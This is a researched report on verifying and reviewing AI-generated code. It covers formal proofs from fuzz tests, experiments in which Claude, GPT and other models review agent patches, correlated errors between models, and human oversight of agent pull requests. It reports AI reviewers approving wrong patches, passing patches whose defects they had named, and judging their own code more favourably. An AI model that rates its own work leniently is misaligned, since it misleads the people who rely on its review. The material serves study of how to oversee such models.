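The project took its specifications from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test already defines how to call a library and what counts as a failure. The proof extends the check from the inputs that were tried to every input up to a given size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property to be proved was that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

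OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian account of the project, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof-checking system. A program with 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Proofs this long are impossible for a person to read, but that isn't necessary if Rocq accepts them.

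The attempt to prove the code safe also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured documents.

The guarantees have definite limits:

- They cover 239 entry points, the places where fuzz tests call the libraries. Functions that these tests never reach have no proof.
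- They cover inputs under 64 MB.
- They apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and rely on a mathematical model of that processor and of Linux. The same library compiled for another processor is different machine code.
- They mostly concern safe execution, not correct results. A library that always returned an empty answer could satisfy the property.

The project went further for zlib, the data-compression code in the Linux kernel. Claude proved that the code follows the published standard for its data format. This is a much stronger result than proving that the code doesn't crash, but it was possible because people had already written down in detail what the code should do.

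### Whether the specification says what was meant

A proof can also fail to match reality because its model of the computer is too simple. The proof of the close-readings function is valid for exact numbers, but Python rounds decimals. For the list [0.1, 0.3] and a threshold of 0.2, the exact difference equals the threshold, so the answer should be False. Python calculates a difference of 0.19999999999999998 and returns True. To prove the function correct under Python's own arithmetic, someone would have to specify how to treat such cases.

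Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the specification and the model. In one case they discuss, Anthropic's Boris Cherny asked Opus 5.5 to write a formal model of one of the company's coding tools, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. They consider the bugs real and the method useful, but say that the method doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this view, but Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, also warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

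If the specification is wrong, a checker can accept a proof of incorrect code, and correct code can be impossible to prove. Both would happen with the flawed postcondition from section one, which requires two *unequal* close numbers whenever the function returns True.

Someone therefore has to read the specification and notice the word "unequal". Reading alone is a weak check here too, since programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment recognized only about half of the incorrect assertions. Examples make a specification easier to judge. A function that always returns False satisfies the flawed postcondition, which shows that the postcondition is too weak. The list [1.0, 5.0, 5.0] shows that it also forbids returning True when the only close readings are equal. A computer can generate such examples, but only someone who knows what the weather station is for can say whether two equal readings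 should count as close.

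## How well AI reviewers catch plausible but wrong code

When a team has no specification to prove its code against, it can ask another language model to review the code. Many teams now do this before merging an agent's patch. These reviewers reject few correct patches but miss many wrong ones. In a November 2026 experiment, three recent Claude models accepted about half of the patches that had passed their original tests but were labelled wrong.

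### What an AI reviewer receives and returns

An AI reviewer always receives the code, usually a description of the task, and sometimes the whole repository. The simplest reviewers can only read this material. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) gave a model one function and told it to work out the purpose, consider unusual inputs, label the code "Correct" or "Incorrect", and supply a better version if needed. A reviewer that works as an agent can also run commands, so it can write a test and run it. A reviewer may produce a verdict, comments for a person to read, or a rewritten program.

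OpenAI's CriticGPT read a question and ChatGPT's answer, then wrote comments that quoted suspicious parts of the code and explained what was wrong with them. To train it, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The programmers also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used these ratings for reinforcement learning.

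CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than programmers from the same pool, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's own errors. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but programmers who started from its comments reported fewer of these and caught about as many real bugs as it did alone.

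Models that had to judge whether code was correct did less well. Cihan and colleagues tested them on 492 functions written by early-2023 AI assistants, of which 258 were wrong. Given the task description, GPT-4o judged 68.5% of the 492 functions correctly and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%. Calling every function wrong would have scored 52%. Both models did worse without the description. GPT-4o also accepted only 42% of HumanEval's reference solutions, all of which pass the benchmark's tests.

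*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) compared eight judges. The best, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 72% of correct Java functions and 50% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplied the odds that a function was correct by 1.44. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, where programmers judged assertions, their approval multiplied the odds by 1.45. The tasks were different, but in both cases approval was only weak evidence of correctness.

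The judges tended to overrate code written by models and underrate code written by people. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, although all of them passed the tests. This comparison exaggerates the bias, because the human-written functions were all correct and so could not be overrated. They also covered every problem, whereas the models probably solved mostly the easier ones. Still, GPT-4-turbo was clearly harsher on the human-written functions, since it rejected only 28% of correct Java functions overall.

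Crupi and colleagues also took correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5 had accepted, and used a program to insert a bug in each. Both models rejected at least 88% of the broken versions. But when the researchers rewrote the Java functions without changing what they did, GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of those too. Inserted bugs seem easier for a model to catch than the errors that models make themselves, but the models may have rejected some of the broken versions because the code looked odd rather than because they detected the bug. All these models are now long out of date.

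### Three Claude models and 90 patches

The most informative recent experiment used real errors made by coding agents. Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, review 90 agent-written patches to Django. All 90 had passed the original tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct according to the strengthened tests described in the previous section and some later corrections to the labels.

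The reviewer received the issue text and the repository with the patch applied. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no access to the web, the official fix or the benchmark's tests. It was told to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. It returned a pass or fail verdict, feedback and a list of findings.

Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. This gave 810 reviews.

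| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.044 |
| | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
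| | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

All three models reviewed patches better at higher effort. At high effort, Opus caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and missed one that it had caught at low effort. Its approval multiplied the odds that a patch was correct by about 1.4 at low effort and 2.1 at high effort. Nearly all of Opus's gain came between low and medium effort, while the two smaller models improved more between medium and high. Shen and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance only for Opus, so the results for the smaller models are more tentative.

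At low effort, Opus approved some patches with hardly any checking. It skipped its reasoning step in 18 of 90 reviews and accepted the patch in all 18, although six of those patches were wrong. Its low false rejection rate at this setting comes partly from accepting patches by default.

#### What review does to 1,000 patches

In the experiment, 61% of the patches were wrong, far more than a team would normally see. The table applies Opus's rates at high effort to 1,000 Django patches that pass the original tests. The strengthened tests would reject 167 of these patches.

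| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 785 | 48 | 833 |
| Wrong | 76 | 91 | 167 |
| Total | 861 | 139 | 1,000 |

Before review, 83.3% of the patches are correct, compared with 91.2% of those accepted. About a third of the rejected patches are also correct, so someone has to check them before discarding them. The reviews would cost about $120.

Haiku at high effort would cost about $8 and raise the share to 89.7%, but it would reject about 95 correct patches and only 82 wrong ones. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends mostly on how much time developers would spend dealing with the extra false rejections, since either reviewer costs little compared with an hour of a programmer's time.

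The value of extra effort also depends on how many patches are wrong. In the experiment, moving Opus from low to medium effort cost $0.41 for each additional wrong patch it caught. If only 16.7% of patches were wrong, the same change would cost about $1.50 per additional catch, and moving from medium to high would cost over $8.

#### Reviews that named the defect and passed the patch

Opus, Sonnet and Haiku accepted wrong patches 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, the feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong. At high effort, this happened in 42 of 80 cases. The reviewers didn't treat the defect as grounds for failing the patch, perhaps because the issue didn't mention it.

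A team that uses only the verdict won't see these warnings. Rejecting every patch that raises a concern might catch many more wrong patches, but we don't know how many correct ones it would also block, because Shen and colleagues didn't analyse the concerns in reviews that accepted correct patches.

In 18 of the 27 rejections of correct patches, the reviewer pointed to a real defect that the official fix also has. These patches still count as correct because they behave like the official fix. Claude models did all of this classification, and no person checked it.

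#### How much depends on the labels

As the previous section noted, 32 of the 55 wrong patches may fail only at something the issue doesn't require. Opus at high effort accepted 17 of those 32. It accepted only one of the six patches that failed at something the issue clearly required, though six is too few for a reliable rate.

If we read the issue more loosely and count the 32 as correct, Opus's approvals look more reliable and its rejections less so. Redoing the calculation for 1,000 patches this way, about 93% would be correct before review, and about 97% of those Opus accepted would be correct. But about two-thirds of those it rejected would also be correct.

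Opus may also have remembered some of the official fixes from its training data. Given only an issue's text, it reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fixes that it could not have copied from the issue. This memory didn't seem to help it reject wrong patches. At high effort, Opus accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it could reproduce the entire fix and 31% when it could reproduce only part of it. It may have accepted patches that resembled the fix it remembered, or the issues whose fixes it could fully reproduce may have been harder to review.

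Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI system review every patch, and another of the paper's three authors belongs to the project. These ties are a reason for caution, although a high false acceptance rate does not help promote such a tool. All the patches come from one well-known project, and the rates could differ for new private code.

### Evidence that a reviewer can check

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, examined whether older or smaller models can review the work of a stronger agent. In one example, an agent's patch was supposed to make a Django search option reject any value other than True or False. The patch checked whether the value was in (True, False), and the agent added a test. But Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the patch still accepted 1.

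A reviewer who sees only the patch can easily miss what it leaves out. Guo and colleagues tested reviewers on a small set of attempts by GPT-5.4. From the patch alone, GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of the defective attempts, and reviewers rejected almost no correct ones. When given an organized summary containing the changed code, the requirements and an unchecked list of things that might be missing, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective attempts but also rejected 86% of the correct ones.

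A list of possible omissions is easy to write for any patch, good or bad. Unless something settles whether an item is really missing, a reviewer who takes the list seriously will reject more good patches as well as more bad ones. Such a list lacks what the researchers call "groundability", meaning that an independent check can answer the disputed question.

The researchers told the reviewers the results of the official tests to see what a decisive check would achieve. The table shows the percentage of attempts each model rejected in a second set of 90 defective and 32 correct attempts.

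| Reviewer | Defective, unchecked summary | Correct, unchecked summary | Defective, with test results | Correct, with test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 75 | 98 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69 | 66 | 96 | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43 | 44 | 91 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51 | 41 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 28 | 19 | 90 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 62 | 100 | 0 |

With the unchecked summary, Llama rejected a larger share of the correct attempts than of the defective ones. With the test results, it made almost no mistakes, and model size mattered much less than the evidence. However, the same official tests determined which attempts counted as defective, so a reviewer could get a perfect score by repeating the result it was given. The experiment therefore shows that most weak models can use a decisive answer, but it doesn't show that they can find one. Even with the test results, Qwen 2.5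 72B rejected 47% of the correct attempts, so Guo and colleagues recommend acting on a clear test result automatically instead of asking a small model to interpret it.

A team reviewing new code has no official tests, so the researchers also built a system that writes its own tests. It keeps a test only if the test fails on the old code, which suggests the test checks the requested change. The system then accepts the patch if the patched code passes the test and rejects it if the code fails. Cases without a usable test go to Llama 3.1 8B, unless a simpler check has already settled them.

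This system rejected 76% of the defective attempts but also 66% of the correct ones. Only 30% of the attempts it accepted for passing a generated test were correct, hardly better than the 26% of all attempts that were correct. A failed test was more useful, since 82% of the attempts that failed one were defective, compared with 74% overall. Some generated tests were too strict and others too lenient. Llama, which judged the cases that no automatic check had settled, made 19 of the 21 false rejections.

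### Rules that the code does not reveal

Reviewers can't catch some errors unless they know a rule from outside the code. Zietsman (2026) tested this in *The Specification as Quality Gate* with three small experiments. Each experiment used five Python functions with one planted bug apiece, and each model reviewed every function five times without a specification.

In the first experiment, Claude caught all five bugs every time. These were familiar mistakes, such as one about leap years. In the second, the bugs broke conventions in finance, tax or aviation. Claude always caught three of them and caught a fourth in four of five reviews. It never caught the fifth, in which the code estimated interest rates between two dates with a straight line, while bond markets use a different curve.

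The third experiment used four reviewers. The table shows how many of five reviews caught each bug.

| What the function does | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates an aircraft's reserve fuel | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Assigns a time to the gas industry's trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Checks the order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
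| Calculates an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. In all five reviews, Claude said the swapped values were the official rules. The diagnosis function broke the rule that a code for an external cause, such as an accident, can't be the main diagnosis, and none of the models mentioned this.

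Zietsman also wrote executable specifications, which are examples that state a starting situation, an action and the required result. These caught every bug, but Zietsman already knew what the bugs were and wrote the examples to expose them. A real specification might not include the case that fails. The test also used only 15 planted bugs, so its percentages are a poor estimate of how often reviewers miss such errors in practice. Still, detection can range from 0% to 100% depending on whether the model has learned the rule.

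Small clues in the code can also affect whether an AI reviewer catches a bug. The gas function at first contained an unused line that hinted at the answer, and Amazon Q caught the bug in all five reviews. After Zietsman removed the line, Amazon Q caught the bug in only two.

Putting the rule in the description gives the reviewer something to compare with the code, but it may also make the reviewer reject correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Jin and Chen found that models often judged correct code to violate its written requirements, particularly when the prompt asked for reasoning steps. In the Claude 5.5 experiment, Opus rejected two correct patches at every level of effort, so its false rejections didn't increase with effort.

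### Whether reviewers share the author's blind spots

An AI reviewer is least useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code, and language models often do share mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was greater for more accurate models and for models from the same developer.

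Programs written by AI can also share errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), agents wrote many versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The 48 versions that passed an initial set of 200 tests then ran on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if errors were independent. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

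Human programmers also made overlapping errors when researchers gave them this specification in 1986, so the problem isn't limited to AI. Even so, when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of three versions, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131.

A majority vote among programs helps more when they come from different models than when one model writes them all. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the success rate from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs' errors had been independent. When all the programs came from the same model, the gain was less than 30% of the possible improvement.

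#### Reviewing one's own code

A model can sometimes catch an error it has just made. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 attempted 116 programming-contest problems, then reviewed their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer couldn't run code and had to return a final program. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, how many solutions the review repaired, and how many it broke.

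| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 repaired, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 repaired, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 repaired, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 repaired, 6 broken) |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed solutions, so a model can be useful as a reviewer of its own code. It may have made some of these repairs by solving the problem again rather than by noticing the error. Claude repaired more of the 33, which could be because it is a different model or just because it was better at these problems.

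As a reviewer, GPT-5.5 made Claude's solutions worse by replacing correct programs with wrong ones, so review by a different model does not always help. A user with both models would have done best to use Claude's code without review. That code solved slightly more problems than the best result for GPT-5.5's code, at about half the cost.

A model may also be more lenient when the context shows that the code is its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judged the same action more favourably when it appeared to be theirs, and that the effect was largest for incorrect code. Crupi and colleagues found only a negligible preference of this kind, but their judges weren't told who had written each function. Starting the review in a new session, without the conversation that produced the code, is an easy precaution.

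#### Adding a second reviewer

As with human reviewers, a second AI reviewer adds less if it misses the same errors as the first. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the same Claude model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The two models would have found about 64% if their misses had been independent.

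The improvement may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its independence. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors in nearly the same set, and the four-point difference from the mixed pair could be due to chance. A program matched the comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked its output by hand.

The Claude 5.5 reviewers' misses show a similar overlap on natural errors. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. Both accepted 21 of the same patches, compared with about 13 if their misses had been independent. A team that required approval from both would therefore still let through 38% of the wrong patches. Repeating a review with one model may help even less. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, it gave the same verdict on every one.

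## Overseeing agents' code in working projects

Most companies that use AI reviewers also keep human ones. Companies have more code to review than before and take longer to approve it. In open-source projects, most pull requests from agents have no human review on the public record.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests that agents submitted to popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI systems, and 16% had some human participation.

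These figures don't show that people treat agents' work more casually than human work. The researchers also compared 9,616 pull requests from agents with 5,574 from people in the same projects:

| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of all pull requests in the first group and 31% in the second, including those that received no review. Their comments differed more. Instructions to an AI system, such as a command to fix formatting errors, made up 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests but only 1.6% on people's. Excluding these instructions and messages to other automatic tools, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 pull requests from agents and 74 per 100 from people. These counts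 still include short comments such as "thanks".

A person may still have read the code carefully before giving an instruction, since they have to notice a fault before telling the agent to repair it. A command to rerun the tests requires no reading. The comparison also doesn't account for the size or difficulty of the changes.

A maintainer who reads every line of a patch and merges it without comment leaves the same record as one who merges it without opening it. So at most 84% of the 33,596 pull requests went without human inspection, and the true share could be much lower.

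In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests in their sample with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the usual share for human work. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's work was the one who had started the agent, while the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than human work if that person counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise.

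In another 2026 study, *Habituation at the Gate*, Agarwal and colleagues found that individual reviewers approved more of agents' code and commented less over time. The two results can both be true if more people review agents' code but each reviewer gradually becomes less strict.

Agents may not have caused this relaxation. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after their projects began using agents. The developers' reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did reviews in projects with no recorded agent activity. Some developers in those projects may have used AI without any record of it, which would hide part of any effect.

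Company developers report more human review than the open-source records show. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers. LeadDev is a publisher for engineering managers, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey. 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, and 47% said their organizations also rely on agents to review code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

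### Where the extra code goes

The best evidence on companies comes from Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026). They used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' work. Firms adopted agents at different times, so the economists could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes over the same months at firms that hadn't.

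The August 2026 version covered 718 firms up to March. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports the results of a November update, which covers 655 firms up to August. The review figures below from the August version come from Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes the news site Ars Technica.

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
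|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Finished tasks | No significant change | +14% (borderline) |
| Time from submission to merging or approval | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

Finished tasks are entries in a firm's task-tracking system that developers have marked as resolved. The August version ruled out a rise of more than 12% in finished tasks. The November estimate is slightly higher, but it is uncertain and comes from a different set of firms and months, so it doesn't show that agents' effect on finished tasks has grown. In both versions, the number of finished tasks rose much less than the amount of code, if it rose at all.

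Woodruff had expected hurried approvals and more faults, but concludes from the update that review is slow because it is effective. The share of pull requests sent back for changes nearly doubled in the August data, and bug reports per developer didn't change significantly in the November data. If reviewers had approved the extra code without checking it carefully, we'd expect more bug reports.

The update estimates that firms spent 43% more labour on review, about the same as the rise in lines of code. If those estimates are comparable, reviewers gave each line roughly as much attention as before, so they may have requested more changes because the code contained more faults, not because they caught a larger share of them. Woodruff adds that firms that pay for this kind of tracking may be unusually disciplined, and that the paper has no data on failures in running systems.

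The same gap between code and finished software appears outside these firms. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) combined the activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. Commits (saved sets of edits) rose by 180% over successive generations of tools, up to autonomous agents, but software releases rose by only 30%. Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Anthropic's Claude Code, said in June 2026 that checking, code review and security were now what slowed the team down, according to the publisher O'Reilly.

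#### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 smaller open-source projects on GitHub that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that didn't. In the first month after adoption, developers added almost four times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months.

The effects on quality lasted longer. Warnings from static analysis, which checks code for likely faults without running it, rose by 30%, and a measure of code complexity rose by 42%. Much of this was because the projects had more code. After the researchers adjusted for project size, the rise in warnings was no longer significant, and complexity was about 9% higher than in similar projects without Cursor.

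Complex code slows later work, but He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain from Cursor. They date adoption from a settings file, which shows that somebody tried Cursor but not how much they used it. They think many developers tried it and gave it up.

The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, so they used much weaker models than today's. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, and many probably had nobody available to review code independently. That may be one reason their quality measures worsened while the firms' bug reports stayed level, although warnings and bug reports measure different things.

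### What successive checks achieve

Suppose that an AI reviewer misses 50% of faulty patches and a human reviewer misses 40%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. In general, the share that gets past both is

m₁ × (share of the first check's misses that the second also misses)

where m₁ is the first check's miss rate. If the human misses only patches that the AI reviewer also misses, the second factor is 80% and the total is 40%, so the AI reviewer has added nothing. If the two never miss the same patch, the total is zero.

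False rejections also increase as more checks are added. The table assumes that 100 of 1,000 patches are faulty and that each check independently rejects 5% of correct patches.

| Checks | Faulty patches accepted | Correct patches accepted | Accepted patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer alone | 50 | 855 | 94.5% |
| Human alone | 40 | 855 | 95.5% |
| Both, with no shared misses | 0 | 812 | 100% |
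| Both, with independent misses | 20 | 812 | 97.6% |
| Both, with as many shared misses as possible | 40 | 812 | 95.3% |

In the last row, the two checks together do slightly worse than the human alone, because the AI reviewer rejects correct patches without catching any faulty ones that the human missed.

Two checks can miss the same faults even if neither influences the other, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Suppose half of the faults are easy and half are hard. The AI reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones, and the human misses 5% and 75%. On average, the AI reviewer misses 50% and the human 40%. Together they miss 34%, rather than the 20% expected if their misses were independent. A third check with the AI reviewer's miss rates would lower this only to 30%, although three independent checks would miss 10%.

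The AI reviewers in section eight overlapped in the same way, since Haiku missed most of the wrong patches that Opus missed. A team choosing a second check should therefore test it on faults the first one missed. A second check is more likely to help if it is a different kind from the first. Shen and colleagues cite evidence that checkers that run code and those that only read it have complementary strengths.

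The arithmetic also holds only if adding a check doesn't change how well the others work. A person who sees that an AI reviewer has approved a patch may read it less carefully, which would raise the human miss rate.

### Reviewing the specification instead of the code

Teams can reduce how much code people have to read by having them approve a description of a change before an agent writes any code. *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory* (Cate, 2026) describes a team whose agents produce about 50 pull requests a day. For each large feature, a person reviews a specification, preferably with sketches of the screens. The team then splits the feature into pieces for the agents and adds a switch that can turn the feature off.

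A specification is shorter than the code, and correcting a misunderstanding at this stage takes little work. But approving the specification doesn't show that the code meets it, so the team still needs to check the code with tests or proofs, or by reading it. The specification may also omit something important, as discussed in section seven.

#### Whether to stop reading every line

Some developers go further and argue that reading generated code line by line is no longer worth the effort. Agarwal and colleagues collected arguments on both sides from 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions, and used a language model to sort them. Their study describes what practitioners believe, and they present its causal claims as proposals for others to test.

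The simplest argument for giving up line-by-line reading is that agents write code faster than people can read it. Reviewing 50 pull requests a day would take one person about seven hours at 8.5 minutes each, the average for the small change in the experiment by Baum and colleagues, and nearly 21 hours at 25 minutes each.

Reviewers also catch fewer faults per hour as the code improves. Suppose a reviewer spends 25 minutes on each patch and catches half of the faulty ones. If 10% of patches are faulty, the reviewer spends about eight hours for each one caught. If only 2% are faulty, that rises to about 42 hours. Whether this is too much time depends on how much damage the fault would have done.

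Managers also put pressure on reviewers to approve code faster. Woodruff reports a projection by Chen and Stratton in which software output rises by 58% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as fast as coding. A manager can shorten approval times by making changes easier to understand or by removing checks, and Woodruff points out that managers can't tell which happened from the figures they see.

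Defenders of reading code reply that it helps reviewers find faults and also teaches them how the code works, which they need to know to judge the next change. Practitioners use the term "comprehension debt" for the understanding a team loses when it merges code that nobody has read closely. Agarwal and colleagues describe a possible loop in which shallow reviews leave people less able to review well later.

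The November data from the firms fit part of this argument. In 83% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, compared with the 17% we'd expect if firms picked reviewers at random. A firm that stops reading its code might therefore find it hard to start again after a serious failure. Nobody has measured how quickly people lose this knowledge, or whether they could get enough of it from an AI system's explanations.

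### Smaller changes and separate reviewers

Agents make it easy to produce large changes, and 67% of people in the LeadDev survey said that pull requests had grown. Woodruff recommends limiting their size and generating half as much code. Splitting the same code into more pull requests doesn't reduce the total reading, as generating less code does. Each pull request also has to wait for approval, and reviewers can miss faults in how the pieces work together. The experiments in section six support small changes mainly over very large ones.

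Another common proposal is that whoever writes a change should not approve it. For AI systems, this means using a different model or at least a new session, since models often share errors (section eight). For people, it means that someone other than the person who gave the agent its task should read the result. A person who wrote an ambiguous request may read the code with the same assumption in mind and not notice that the request could mean something else.

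The person who requested the code knows best what it was for, so a separate reviewer may approve a tidy solution to the wrong problem. The requester can check whether the program does what they wanted, while the second reviewer looks for faults in how it does it. Teams would also have to decide who is accountable for the result. When LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automatic system merges it, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it.

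### Matching scrutiny to possible harm

A team that can't read everything closely can choose what to read by how much damage a fault could do. The expected benefit of a review is

(chance of a fault) × (share of faults the reviewer catches) × (cost of the fault)

If 2% of changes are faulty and a reviewer catches half of them, reviewing a change whose failure would cost $50,000 saves $500 on average. Reviewing a change whose failure would cost $500 saves only $5, which is less than the reviewer's time is worth.

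Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that an engineer responsible for the area should review changes to payments, access rights, database structure and shared interfaces, whoever wrote them. CodeRabbit releases most of its own low-risk changes without human review. It tracks the faults each engineer introduces, and those who release risky changes without asking for a review lose the freedom to skip it until their record improves. CodeRabbit profits if teams hand more review to AI, and Kerner's article gives no failure rates for this arrangement.

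Deciding which changes are risky is the weak point. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. The Django password patch in section seven differed from the official fix in one short expression, and someone sorting changes by size could easily have called it low-risk. Simple rules based on which files a change touches are harder to get wrong than judging each patch, but they will miss harm that starts in an unexpected file.

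Sorting changes by importance seems likely to save time. Practitioners in the collection by Agarwal and colleagues expected review rules to speed up approval if they require a human signature only for important changes, and to slow it down if they require one for every change.

### Auditing a random sample

None of these arrangements measures how many faults still get through. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organizations track defects that reach users, and 24% said their organizations track no review measures. Defect reports also miss some faults, since users find only the ones they run into.

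A team could instead choose some patches at random after review and examine them much more thoroughly, with new tests and a second reader. Suppose reviewers have accepted 900 of 1,000 patches and rejected 100:

| Reviewers' decision | Patches | Audited | Found faulty | Estimated faulty in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 900 | 100 | 6 | 54 |
| Rejected | 100 | 50 | 30 | 60 |

Reviewers accepted an estimated 54 faulty patches and rejected 60, so the false acceptance rate is 54 / (54 + 60), or 47%. The team has to audit rejected patches as well as accepted ones to estimate how many faulty patches reviewers stopped. The same audit suggests that reviewers rejected about 40 of 886 correct patches, a false rejection rate of 4.5%.

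The estimate is rough. With six faulty patches in a sample of 100, the true share of faulty patches among those accepted could plausibly be from 3% to 12%, which puts the false acceptance rate between about 30% and 65%. At an hour per patch, the audit would take 150 hours. A small team might need to spread it over several months, and its agents and its reviewers' habits may change in that time. If the auditors miss faults, they will underestimate the share of accepted patches that are faulty.

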